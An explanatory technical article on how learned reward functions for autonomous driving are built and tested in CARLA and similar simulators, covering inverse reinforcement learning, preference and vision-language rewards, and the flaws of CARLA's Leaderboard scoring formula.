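# Testing Learned Reward Functions in Simulated Urban Driving: What CARLA and Similar Simulators Can and Cannot Show About Safety

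## The basic notions and the argument under test

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, receives a number that rates what just happened, and adjusts itself to score higher next time. A simulator lets it learn to drive this way, crashing thousands of times without hurting anyone. The software also needs a rule that scores its driving. Engineers can write this rule by hand or fit it to data on how people drive or which drives they prefer. When a car trained on a fitted rule crosses a simulated city without hitting anything, the result supports only part of the conclusion that the rule is good and that the car would be safe on a real road. How large a part depends on several assumptions, any of which can fail while the others hold.

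### A car at a junction

The *state* is everything about a driving situation that affects what happens next. For a car twenty metres from a junction where the light has just turned red, it includes the car's position and speed, the colour of the light, and the positions and movements of other road users. An *action* is what the software does at a given instant, typically setting the steering, throttle and brake. The *policy* is the trained system that maps what the car observes to an action or, in many designs, to a short planned path that a simpler controller follows. The *planner* is the part that chooses the path and speed, given the positions of roads and other road users. The *ego vehicle* is the car that the policy drives, as opposed to the surrounding traffic.

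The *reward function* gives a number to each step of the drive. Suppose that a step lasts one second, that the car earns 1 for every step in which it moves forward, and that a collision costs it 20. The *return* is the total over the drive. Zhu and Zhao (2021), in *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning*, give the standard form:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

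With γ set to 1, a car that drives straight through the junction moves in each of the next five steps and earns 5. A car that rolls up to the line, waits for three steps and then goes earns 2. If running the light leads to a crash with probability p, its expected return is 5 − 20p, which is more than 2 whenever p is below 0.15. So a reasonable-sounding reward that punishes a crash twenty times as heavily as it rewards a second of progress trains the car to run every red light where the chance of a crash is under 15%. The designer could raise the collision penalty or add a *rule term*, a penalty for crossing on red whether or not any harm follows, but either way would have to choose how large the penalty should be.

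### Rewards written by hand and rewards learned from people

In the paper that introduced the CARLA simulator, Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) used a hand-written reward of a common type, a weighted sum of five terms. They chose both the terms and the weights. Speed and progress towards the goal raised the reward, while collision damage and overlap with the pavement or the opposite lane lowered it.

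A *learned reward* gets its weights, and sometimes its terms, from data, which can be recorded human drives, comparisons between pairs of drives, or ratings. The classic method, *inverse reinforcement learning*, starts from demonstrations and searches for a reward function under which they would have been roughly the best driving available.

Researchers learn reward functions from human driving because hand-made ones are hard to justify. Zhu and Zhao reviewed the hand-made designs in the literature and found that they "rely heavily on empirical designs" with little theory behind them, and that retuning the parameters could produce substantially different driving. In the junction example, raising the collision penalty from 20 to 40 makes the car run the light only when the chance of a crash is below 7.5%. Hardly anyone could say which penalty is right, but every human driver trades progress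 against risk many times a day, and recordings of human driving are plentiful.

Behaviour cloning uses such recordings more directly, by training the policy to output whatever the human did in each recorded state. According to Zhu and Zhao, it does well in situations that the recordings cover and badly elsewhere, because small errors compound until the car is somewhere no demonstrator ever was. A reward function can, in principle, still be useful there. For example, if the car has drifted half across the lane marking, a reward for staying in lane still scores steering back more highly, even if no recording contains that situation. But it is hard to say whether a reward fitted to the recordings would give sensible numbers so far from its data.

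Some recent work trains driving agents without human data. Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *PufferDrive 2.0* that with enough simulated experience "any precisely specified objective can, in principle, be optimized". Their main example is Gigaflow, a system whose simulated cars learned by driving among copies of themselves. In *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues report an open-source counterpart whose agents trained entirely on synthetic driving in CARLA's maps and came close to the state of the art on planning benchmarks they had not trained for. Without human data, a designer has to specify the reward. Designed rewards are therefore a serious alternative to learned ones, and the case for learned rewards rests largely on the difficulty of specifying good driving precisely, which remains even though optimising an objective has become easier.

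### CARLA and its neighbours

CARLA, short for Car Learning to Act, is a free, open-source simulator of urban driving. Its website lists German Ros, Vladlen Koltun and Antonio López as founders, and two non-profit organisations, the Computer Vision Center in Barcelona and the Embodied AI Foundation, as the team behind it. CARLA is built on Unreal Engine, a commercial game engine. A server computes the physics and draws the scene. A client program, often a Python script that contains the policy, sends driving commands to the server and receives sensor readings.

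The 2017 version of CARLA had two towns, one for training and one for testing. Dosovitskiy and colleagues built them by laying out roads and then placing houses, vegetation and traffic lights by hand. A basic controller kept the other cars in lane, made them obey lights and speed limits, and chose their turns. Pedestrians followed a map that favoured pavements and crossings but let them step into the road anywhere. The user could choose between midday and sunset light and among nine kinds of weather, some with puddles. The team adjusted the parameters of the engine's standard car model to make the vehicle physics realistic. Other parts of the simulator were plainly game-like. For example, when a car hit a pedestrian, the simulator deleted the pedestrian and soon created another elsewhere.

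The current release is CARLA 1.0, which runs on Unreal Engine 5.8. CARLA's site lists 15 maps, 26 vehicle models, 37 pedestrian models, cameras, lidar (laser ranging), radar and satellite positioning. The release is recent. The project was still issuing updates on the old engine in September 2025, when *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025) announced, among other things, the first support for driving on the left. In November 2026 TIER IV (2026), the company behind the open-source driving software Autoware, announced that it had contributed to CARLA 1.0's native support for Autoware.

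Version numbers matter when reading results, because a policy tested in CARLA in 2018 met different traffic on different streets from one tested there in 2026. CARLA added the Traffic Manager, the module that now steers the surrounding cars, in December 2019 and a deterministic version of it a year later, according to its release history.

Three other simulators come up often in this field. Motional's nuPlan builds its tests from recorded drives in real cities and replaces the human driver with the planner under test. Waymo's Waymax also starts from recorded traffic, but it reduces every road user to a moving box and renders no camera images, so that it can run many scenes in parallel. PufferDrive sacrifices the most detail for speed. Cornelisse and colleagues report training at up to 300,000 steps per second on a single graphics processor, using road maps from Waymo's data or CARLA.

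### Open loop, closed loop and what the car can see

The easiest way to test a policy is to give it a recorded scene and measure how much its plan differs from what the human driver did. This is called an *open-loop* test because the policy's plan doesn't affect the input it gets next.

A plan's distance from a recorded drive can be a poor guide to its quality. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) illustrates this with a drive recorded at 100 km/h. A plan that keeps to the lane but slows to 70 km/h falls further behind the recording every second, and its average distance from it is 18.75 metres. A plan that holds the speed but swerves 1.8 metres to the right, off the drivable road, has an average distance of 0.90 metres, so it rates about twenty times better by this measure. A simple score that checks whether the car stays on the road and makes progress ranks the two plans the other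 way, giving 0.70 for slowing down and zero for the swerve.

In a *closed-loop* test, the car's actions change what happens next. If it brakes late at the junction, it is over the line at the next step and has to respond to the crossing traffic from there. Errors can build up, and so can recoveries, and neither shows in an open-loop test. NAVSIM, an earlier benchmark that KE:SAI describes, falls between the two. It simulates a planned path for a few seconds but does not let the policy revise the path along the way. CARLA runs in closed loop, which is a large part of its appeal for testing rewards, because a reward is supposed to shape a whole sequence of actions and the car never carries one out in an open-loop test.

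The other main choice is what input the policy receives. It can get the camera images or lidar returns that a real car would have, and work out from them where everything is. Or the simulator can supply that information directly, as *privileged state*. Since its first version, CARLA has provided the exact location and bounding box of every car and pedestrian, along with the state of the traffic lights. Privileged state suits research on rewards because it rules out failure to see a pedestrian as an explanation for a crash. However, no car on a real street has such a feed. A good result on privileged state is therefore evidence about the planner, but it doesn't show how the same planner would perform with camera input, where a shadow might be mistaken for a kerb.

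### The argument

Dosovitskiy and colleagues presented simulation as a necessary part of verifying a driving system, because some situations, such as a child running into the road, are too dangerous to stage. CARLA's current documentation likewise lists the evaluation of complete driving systems, in scenarios that nobody could safely set up on a real road, among the simulator's uses. These are sound reasons to simulate. From there it is a short step to taking a good simulated result as evidence of safety, and for a learned reward that step takes five premises:

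1. The score measures good driving.
2. The map and task represent city driving.
3. The learned reward is what made the driving good.
4. Simulated conduct carries over to the road.
5. There was enough driving to support the claimed failure rate.

*Conclusion: a car trained on this reward is safe.*

The junction example shows how each premise could fail. CARLA's main measure, the driving score, combines the share of the route completed with penalties for *infractions*, the events that count against the car. If running a red light were not on the list of infractions, a car that ran every light could have a perfect score, and premise 1 would fail. Premise 2 fails if the test town has only junctions with lights, because real cities also have junctions where drivers must judge a gap in oncoming traffic.

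Premise 3 is the least obvious of the five. Suppose that the human drivers in the data always stopped at red, and that crossing would have led to a crash one time in a hundred. A reward with a strong rule term would explain their stopping, but so would a reward with no rule term and a collision penalty above 300, since 5 − 300 × 0.01 = 2. Cars trained on either reward stop at the test junction and get the same score. They behave differently on an empty street at three in the morning, where the chance of a crash is close to zero and only the car trained with the rule term still stops. It is also possible that the reward had little to do with the car stopping at the test junction, because a separate emergency-braking routine added by the engineers may have overridden the policy.

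Premise 4 concerns the *reality gap*, the difference between what happens in a simulated test and what would happen in the matching real one. For example, a simulator may not reproduce how tyres grip a wet road or how real drivers lose patience. As for premise 5, a hundred crossings without a crash would not rule out a crash rate of one in two hundred, because a car with that rate would manage such a run about 60% of the time.

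Strong support for one premise does not make up for weak support for another. If a score leaves out red lights, a million simulated kilometres will not correct the omission. A single choice in the design of a test can also strengthen one premise while weakening another. Using privileged state, for example, makes it easier to credit the reward for a good drive (premise 3) but harder to apply the result to real roads (premise 4).

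The same tests can also support conclusions that require much less evidence. One is that *this reward has a visible fault*, which a single drive can establish. If the car runs a red light and the reward function gives that drive a higher total than one in which the car stops, the reward favours the wrong behaviour, however small the map and however short the test. If the reward function gives stopping the higher total and the car runs the light anyway, the failure probably lies in the training. A fault in the reward may also depend on some quirk of the simulator, so it is worth checking whether the same incentive would exist on a real street.

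Another modest conclusion is that *reward A beats reward B here*. Supporting it requires an experiment that changes only the reward and keeps the simulator version, map, traffic, training method and amount of training fixed. Each reward also needs several training runs, since one run may be lucky. Such an experiment supplies a comparative version of premise 3, and premises 2 and 4 are unnecessary because the conclusion covers only the conditions tested. Premise 1 is still needed, because A has to beat B at something that matters. Shared benchmarks exist for such comparisons, although KE:SAI cautions that a model's rank can depend on which tasks the benchmark includes. A ranking also doesn't show how often either car fails. Reward A may lead to half as many collisions as reward B while both cars crash far more often than an ordinary human driver.

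## How a driving reward is learned and put to use in a simulator

Most studies of learned driving rewards follow roughly the same steps. Researchers collect driving data, fit a reward function to it, use the reward to control a car in a simulator, and measure how the car drives. Some studies only fit a reward and check its values against recordings, without training a car on it. Others fit the reward to scores computed by a simulator instead of human judgements.

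There are two common ways to turn a reward into behaviour. Reinforcement learning uses the reward only to train the policy, so the finished car drives without the reward. Alternatively, a planner keeps generating candidate paths, the reward function scores them, and the car follows the highest-scoring one. DriveIRL and TreeIRL, which have both driven on public roads, work this way. Scoring limits the damage a bad reward can do, because the car can only take a path the planner has generated. Reinforcement learning has no such limit and may find unforeseen behaviour that the reward overrates.

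Engineers usually add hand-written terms or checks to the learned part of a driving reward. "Learned reward" can therefore mean anything from a reward fitted almost entirely to data to a hand-written one with a small learned part.

### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Recorded drives can fit more than one reward, as with the drivers who always stopped at red. Even a reward of zero for everything fits them, because it makes all driving equally good, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that infinitely many reward functions could explain an expert's behaviour. Maximum-entropy IRL narrows the choice. It assumes that drivers take better paths more often, though not always the best one, and it assumes as little else about them as possible. The probability of a path is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward:

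P(path) = exp(R(path)) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(R) over all the paths that the driver could have taken, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the basic version, R is a weighted sum of features, quantities that an engineer can measure along a path:

R(path) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist and can stay behind, pass with a wide gap or squeeze past. The features are progress, measured in tens of metres, and closeness to the cyclist, scored from 0 to 3. Of 100 recorded drivers, 35 stay behind, 57 pass wide and 8 squeeze past.

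| Path | Progress | Closeness | Recorded drivers | Predicted, weights 1 and −1 | Predicted, weights 1 and −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 2 | 0 | 35% | 21% | 35% |
| Pass wide | 4 | 1 | 57% | 58% | 57% |
| Squeeze past | 5 | 3 | 8% | 21% | 8% |

With a first guess of 1 for the progress weight and −1 for the closeness weight, the three rewards are 2, 3 and 2. Their exponentials are 7.4, 20.1 and 7.4, which add up to 34.9, so the model predicts that 21% of drivers squeeze past. Fitting changes the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the rule for each step, which is to raise a feature's weight if its average in the recordings is higher than the current weights predict, and to lower the weight if the average is lower. The recorded drivers have an average closeness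 of 0.81 and the first guess predicts 1.21, so the closeness weight falls. The fit ends with weights of about 1 for progress and −1.5 for closeness.

Even then, the data don't fully determine the reward. Adding 10 to the rewards of all three paths changes none of the probabilities. Doubling both weights keeps the paths in the same order but raises the predicted share of wide passes from 57% to 72%, so the size of the weights reflects how consistently people drive as well as what they care about. A more serious problem is that none of the three paths crosses a red light. If a third feature counted red lights crossed, the data would not determine its weight, however many more drivers were recorded behind cyclists.

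Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem in general form. Demonstrations in a single environment determine only some components of the reward, no matter how many there are. Earlier work they cite showed that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics (the rules by which actions change the state) can resolve the ambiguity. Villin and colleagues let the learner choose where the expert demonstrates next, and it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. They mention that road conditions are easy to vary in driving simulators. Researchers who rely on recordings of ordinary traffic can't choose where the expert demonstrates, and the theory also assumes that the researcher already has the right list of features.

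A real driver has far more than three options, so nobody can compute Z exactly. One remedy is to sample a finite set of paths with a planner and treat the path closest to the human's as the human's choice. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) uses this method for small vehicles traveling side by side.

An early example with a full-sized car is *Driving with Style* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019), in which a Volkswagen team worked with a prototype vehicle. Their planner generated about 4,000 candidate paths in each planning cycle and scored them on 12 hand-picked features. Seven described the car's motion, such as its acceleration, and others included its distance from the lane centre and the kerb. The 12 weights were learned, but an expert still set the discount factor. For safety, the team relied on separate constraints that the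 chosen path also had to satisfy.

When learning started from random weights, it cut the average distance between the planner's path and the human's by 73% on straight roads and 43% on curves. When it started from weights that an expert had tuned, the cuts were 22% and 4%, so on curves the learned reward was hardly better than the expert's. These results are also open-loop, because Rosbach and colleagues replayed recorded drives and moved the car back to the human's position after every planning cycle. They recorded the drives in static surroundings with object recognition switched off, so the fit did not account for other road users. Later work, such as *HAD-Gen* (2025), uses the same linear form in traffic simulation. *HAD-Gen* grades driving by risk, using the time gap to the car ahead and the time to a collision, and fits the weights so that simulated drivers reproduce human trajectories.

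### Adversarial imitation

A weighted sum can only contain features that somebody thought of. Adversarial imitation replaces the sum with a neural network, the *discriminator*, which learns to distinguish recorded human driving from the policy's driving. Training alternates between the two networks, updating the discriminator to classify the driving more accurately and the policy to produce driving that the discriminator classifies as human.

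In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the policy is the only product. As the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) explains, GAIL matches how often the learner and the human take each action in each state and doesn't recover an explicit reward. Adversarial IRL uses the same contest but gives the discriminator a structure from which researchers can extract a reward function. If D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step came from a human, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the reward for that step as

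r = log D − log(1 − D)

A step with D at 0.9 earns 2.2, one at 0.5 earns nothing and one at 0.1 costs 2.2.

At least two studies have used GAIL in CARLA. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving on Urban Environments* (Couto, 2021) proposed two variants that drive using three front cameras and nine other inputs, including the car's velocity and the next point on the route. *Hierarchical Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Mid-level Input Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2023) followed with tests in Town 1 and Town 2, measuring the driving score and the number of collisions and red-light infractions per kilometre. Good driving in such tests shows that the imitation worked, but it doesn't show that the learned reward function could be reused on another car. If the policy imitated perfectly, the discriminator could only guess, so D would be 0.5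 everywhere and the reward would give a new policy nothing to learn from.

Adversarial rewards also have a flaw that affects safety. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025), which uses adversarial IRL to create simulated traffic, notes that the discriminator usually classifies the policy's driving correctly, which makes the average reward negative. If each step has a reward of −2.2, a car that drives for ten steps collects −22, while one that crashes after two steps, ending the episode, collects only −4.4. A stronger discriminator therefore weakens the incentive to avoid a crash. The study adds an offset that raises the average reward to a target level and so acts as a bonus for surviving. The designers choose this target, so the reward includes a hand-set safety term in addition to what is learned from data.

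### Learning from comparisons

People who can't put a number on a drive can often say which of two drives they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into a reward:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

This is the maximum-entropy formula with only two candidates, and it depends only on the difference between R(A) and R(B). The reward is usually a neural network, and training minimises the following loss, summed over all comparisons:

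L = −Σ log P(chosen drive preferred to rejected drive)

If the network rates A two points above B, the model gives A an 88% chance of being picked. The comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if the person picks A and 2.13 if they pick B, in which case the next update moves the two ratings closer together.

To collect training data in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Lane Changing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), researchers ran a pre-trained policy on a virtual road and showed evaluators random pairs of segments from its drives. Evaluators picked one segment from each pair, and the researchers discarded pairs that an evaluator found incomparable. Rankings yield comparisons faster, since ranking four drives produces six pairs. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), experts ranked videos from a racing simulator with no other information about the drives, and the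 researchers converted the rankings into pairs.

Comparisons are a poor way to learn how much a crash matters, because the model estimates the strength of a preference from how often people disagree. If everyone prefers a brisk drive to a slow one, and everyone prefers a slow drive to a crash, the data don't show that the second preference is far more important. Researchers would need pairs that set progress against risk, such as a brisk drive with a near miss and a slow drive without one. The clips also have to include crashes, and clips from a competent policy seldom will.

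AI models now make some of these judgements. The reward model in *Gen-Drive* (2024) learns from pairs of generated traffic scenes, and GPT-4o picks the better scene when other measures don't decide. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model writes several reward functions for a racing game, and each is used to train an agent. A vision-language model then compares the agents in pairs, and a Bradley-Terry model ranks them from those comparisons. This scales better than asking people, but the models' choices may not match people's.

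### Learning from altered drives

In a simulator, researchers can produce bad driving on purpose. For *RELACS*, Çakar, Hamdan and colleagues used CARLA to build a dataset of expert drives and altered versions of them, for example with the car taking a different turn or failing to brake. Their network takes a short video segment and predicts an infraction penalty, the value of the current state, the distance covered and a set of subtasks. The reward is thus largely an estimate of CARLA's scoring, made from video without access to the simulator's internal state.

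On test clips from the same dataset, the predicted rewards had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the true scores. Vista and VIPER, two earlier methods that rely on a video-prediction model's confidence, reached 0.08 and 0.11. Both rated crashes about as highly as good driving.

Çakar and colleagues then tested the reward on real recordings. On driving videos from YouTube, it averaged 0.92 for expert driving, 0.82 for near crashes and 0.54 for crashes, with a rank correlation of 0.66. The ordering learned in CARLA therefore carried over to real video. But near crashes scored only 0.10 below expert driving, so a car trained on this reward might do too little to avoid them. Real driving from the nuScenes dataset also averaged 0.92, which suggests that the model seldom gives normal driving a low score. On clips from NAVSIM, the predicted distance covered rose from 0.19 for slower driving to 0.29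 for the real drive and 0.38 for faster driving, as it should.

These results all come from rating existing video, and the team trained no policy on the reward. A reward can rank existing clips well and still fail in reinforcement learning, where training pushes the policy towards whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour unlike anything in the clips.

*CREStE* (2025), a navigation system for mobile robots tested outside CARLA, also learns from altered paths. People supply alternative paths that go against their preferences, and the system uses these in its IRL objective. This takes human effort, but it puts human judgements about what makes a path bad into the reward, whereas RELACS relies mostly on CARLA's penalties.

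### Vision-language models as rewards

A vision-language model makes it possible to write the goal as a sentence. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) gives the usual formula:

r = sim(f_I(o), f_L(l))

Here f_I turns the image o into a vector (a list of numbers), f_L does the same for the sentence l, and sim is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Both encoders were trained on large collections of captioned images to produce similar vectors for matching images and captions. The reward is therefore learned from general images and captions rather than from records of how people drive.

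Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *DriveMind*, use a pair of sentences, such as "the car is about to crash" for the present danger and "no collisions occur" for the ideal. When the scene looks unfamiliar, a second, smaller model writes a new pair to suit it. The reward at each step is

r = r_task + ρ₁ (speed × centring × heading × stability) + ρ₂ (½ cos(v, ideal) − ½ cos(v, present)) + λ cos(v′, ideal)

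where v encodes the current bird's-eye image and v′ is a prediction of the next one. The task reward, for instance for progress along the route, and the four-factor product are hand-written. The factors are conventional: *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists heading alignment and steering smoothness among the terms that CARLA studies commonly use. Each factor runs from 0 to 1, so a car far out of its lane earns nothing from the product. Wasif and colleagues describe this as a hard safety veto, but it is weaker than that, because the formula adds the other terms separately and they can stay positive when the product is zero.

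The learned share of the reward is small. The implementation sets both ρ₁ and ρ₂ to 1.0 and λ to 0.05, although the paper's derivation makes ρ₁ much larger than ρ₂. Even with equal weights, the semantic term, which uses the two sentences, averaged only 0.13 per step in CARLA's Town 2, while the product reaches 1 when the car drives as intended.

The team trained each policy for a million steps in Town 2, with up to 40 other vehicles, and repeated the training with three random seeds. Cars trained with the full reward reached their goal without a collision in 97% of episodes, with a spread of 6 percentage points across seeds. VLM-RL, an earlier method with a fixed pair of sentences, reached 93% with a spread of 4 points, so the experiment doesn't clearly show which method is better. The reported results come from Town 2, where the cars had trained, although the experimental plan also named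 four other towns.

Removing parts of the reward had much larger effects. Without the hand-written product, the success rate was 0% and the car averaged 0.58 km/h. The success rate was 67% without the semantic term and 87% without the prediction term. LORD, a comparison method that rewards only dissimilarity to a description of a bad outcome, also had a success rate of 0%, presumably because a car can earn that reward by staying parked. A variant that also rewards speed succeeded in 67% of episodes. In these experiments, the semantic reward considerably improved a hand-written one but couldn't replace it.

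Wasif and colleagues also computed the semantic term for 10,000 real dash-cam frames. The average fell only slightly, from 0.130 to 0.118, which they take as evidence of transfer. But the share of frames with a negative reward rose from 12.0% to 22.6%. Similar averages also don't show that the dangerous frames were the ones with low scores.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DriveReward*, instead train a vision-language model specifically to mark driving. It receives a front-camera image, the car's speed and acceleration, a navigation command and a planned path. It writes out some reasoning and then scores the path. Five of the scores follow the NAVSIM benchmark: no at-fault collision (NC), staying on the drivable area (DAC), progress (EP), time to collision (TTC) and comfort (C). A hand-written formula combines them:

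PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

A path that leaves the drivable area gets a total score of zero, however good the rest of it is. Two further scores measure whether the path follows the navigation command and whether it is legal, which here means not running red lights or crossing solid lines.

Rules computed six of the seven scores used as labels, and another vision-language model, Qwen3.5, judged the seventh, legality. No human preferences went into the labels. The model therefore mainly learns to estimate from an image what the rules would compute from exact positions. The team added bad paths to the training data because ordinary recordings contain so few. On test scenes, the model was right about collisions 80.6% of the time and about the drivable area 81.2% of the time. Several larger general-purpose models were right about collisions between 30% and 64% of the time. Still,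 getting roughly one path in five wrong is a high error rate for a safety term.

For the closed-loop test, Chen and colleagues used Bench2Drive, a benchmark that runs in CARLA. They took a policy trained by imitation on the benchmark's data and trained it further with three different rewards.

| Reward in further training | Driving score | Success rate (%) | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 40.2 | 14.5 | 42.9 |
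| PDMS predicted by the learned model | 51.4 | 20.8 | 19.2 |
| PDMS computed by rules | 55.0 | 25.0 | 14.8 |
| Rules plus predicted command following and legality | 57.1 | 27.2 | 11.4 |

The reward labels came only from nuPlan's recordings of real cities, so the rise from 40.2 to 51.4 shows that the reward is useful on CARLA's artificial images too. However, the team had first pre-trained the model on ten other driving datasets. Exact rules did better than the learned estimate of them, but the learned version works where exact positions aren't available. In the best-scoring variant, the learned scores make up a quarter of the weighted average, and rules still compute the collision and drivable-area factors that multiply it. Each row reports a single figure without a spread across training runs, so the two-point gap between the last two rows may be partly luck.

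The drop in comfort may not mean the ride got rougher. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that Bench2Drive's comfort measure has a correlation of 0.97 with the time a car spends standing still, so a policy that gets stuck less often would lose comfort points even if its ride were just as smooth.

Chen and colleagues also tested the model as a path scorer. On NAVSIM, a planner proposed four paths per scene and the model picked one, which raised the average PDMS from 90.3 to 90.5. Always picking the best of the four would have given 93.0. The model's choices raised the progress score from 84.4 to 87.1 but slightly reduced safety, with the collision score falling from 98.4 to 98.0.

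### Learning a simulator's scores

Jiang, Heng and colleagues (2025), in *IRL-VLA*, set out to avoid running a simulator during reinforcement learning. They trained what they call a reward world model to predict eight of NAVSIM's sub-scores from camera images and a planned path. The name refers to inverse reinforcement learning, but the method differs from the cyclist example, where the reward had to be inferred from people's choices. Here NAVSIM's rules scored a large set of paths, and the network learned to reproduce the scores. Its loss is the weighted sum of the gaps between predicted and true sub-scores:

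L = Σ w_m |predicted_m − true_m|

The sum runs over all the paths and all eight sub-scores m. To cover bad driving as well as good, the team included half-finished paths from the planner's generation process, typical path shapes from human driving, and cars placed in different starting positions. Human influence on this reward comes mainly from the benchmark's designers, who decided what to count and how heavily to weight it.

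The policy first learned by imitation. It then trained on the predicted scores with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy, while an imitation term kept it near human driving. The study used NAVSIM, not CARLA. On a set of difficult scenes, the overall score rose from 74.4 to 74.9. Progress improved from 83.9 to 96.2, but the collision score worsened from 98.3 to 96.9 and the drivable-area score from 92.4 to 91.3. The overall gain also depended on the imitation term's weight. A weight of 0.5 gave the 74.9, but weights of 1.0 and 0.1 gave 73.9 and 73.4, both below the score before reinforcement learning.

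The shift from safety towards progress may come from how the reward combines its parts. The benchmark multiplies the collision and drivable-area scores into the total, so a serious failure on either cancels the credit for everything else. Jiang and colleagues write their learned reward as a weighted sum, in which a collision lowers the total by a fixed amount that extra progress can partly offset. If training used the sum as written, even perfect predictions of the eight sub-scores would have given the policy a weaker incentive to avoid collisions than the benchmark does.

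## What a driving score measures

NAVSIM's score and CARLA's driving score each combine progress and safety into one number. A car can score high by driving carefully, or by getting far enough to make up for a serious mistake. Whether the score measures good driving, as Premise 1 claims, therefore depends on how large the penalties are and whether the test software computes them correctly.

### The formula and its versions

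CARLA's team runs a public ranking of driving systems, the Leaderboard, in which each car follows a set of routes through traffic. Under the current rules, CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the score for one route is

driving score = R × P

where R is the percentage of the route that the car completes and P is a penalty that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction. The overall score is the average over all routes. In version 2.1,

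P = 1 / (1 + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + …)

Here n₁ is the number of infractions of one type, c₁ is the coefficient for that type, and so on. The older versions instead multiplied P by a fixed factor for each infraction. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* and *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* list the same factors for collisions, red lights and stop signs. Version 2.0 added the other three penalties in the table.

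| Infraction | Coefficient (2.1) | P after one infraction (2.1) | Factor (1.0 and 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Collision with a fixed object | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.70 (2.0 only) |
| Staying blocked in a scenario for four minutes | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.70 (2.0 only) |
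| Driving much slower than nearby traffic | up to 0.40 | 0.71 at worst | 0.70 at worst (2.0 only) |
| Running a stop sign | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The new formula penalizes a single infraction about as much as the old one, but it penalizes many infractions much less. After a car runs ten red lights, P is 0.20 in version 2.1 and 0.03 in version 2.0. In every version, distance driven off the road adds nothing to the score, and the route ends if the car strays more than 30 metres from it or takes no action for 180 simulated seconds.

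### Three drives

Suppose one car completes a route but runs a red light, a second completes it but hits a pedestrian, and a third drives without error until it stalls 40% of the way along.

| Drive | R | Score (2.1) | Score (2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full route, one red light | 100 | 71.4 | 70 |
| Full route, one pedestrian struck | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Faultless, stalls at 40% | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The driving score ranks the car that hit someone above the car in the third drive, which hurt nobody and broke no rule. A ranking by harm would put the third drive first.

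Penalising stalling makes sense, because a score that counted only infractions would give full marks to a parked car. But the designers had to decide how to weigh infractions against route completion, and in both versions hitting a pedestrian lowers the score as much as leaving half the route undriven. The penalty coefficient is also the same whether the car was moving at walking pace or at 50 km/h. The driving score is best understood as a measure of task performance, with deductions for mistakes.

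The version can even change which of two drives scores higher. A drive that runs two red lights scores 49 in version 2.0, just below the score for hitting a pedestrian, but 55.6 in version 2.1, above the score for hitting a pedestrian.

The Leaderboard also reports the rate of each type of infraction per kilometre. These rates are more useful for assessing safety than the driving score, in which distance covered can offset a collision.

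### Why the formula changed

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, showed that the older formula rewarded cars for giving up. Suppose that a car's infractions shrink P by a factor I for every kilometre it drives. If it stops after completing a fraction x of a route L kilometres long, its expected score is roughly

100 × x × I^(xL)

Driving further raises x, the fraction of the route completed, but shrinks the infraction multiplier exponentially, so the score is highest if the car stops at x = −1/(L ln I). For the team's own model, TransFuser++, which learned by imitation and not from a reward, the route length L was about 10.3 kilometres and the multiplier per kilometre I was about 0.43. The formula puts the best stopping point at 11.5% of the route, or 1.18 kilometres.

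The team programmed the car to stop a little beyond that. On the long validation routes in CARLA's Town 13, it then completed 11% of the route instead of 69%, and its driving score rose from 0.96 to 5.10. None of the good entries on the Leaderboard had completed more than about 18% of the distance, so Zimmerlin and colleagues concluded that all of them were stopping early, deliberately or not.

The CARLA team said it introduced version 2.1 in March 2025 because the earlier formula could reward a car for stopping before the end of its route. It advises against comparing scores across the two versions. The new formula removes that incentive. If a car commits infractions at a steady rate, its expected score is roughly proportional to x/(1 + kx), where x is the share of the route completed and k is a constant, so the score keeps rising as the car drives farther. Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed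 a different fix, which multiplies the share of the route completed by the penalty per kilometre instead of the accumulated penalty.

The drawback of CARLA's fix is that the worse a car has already done, the less a further collision lowers its score. On a completed route, hitting one pedestrian takes 50 points off the score, hitting a second takes off about 17, and hitting a third about 8.

### Bench2Drive

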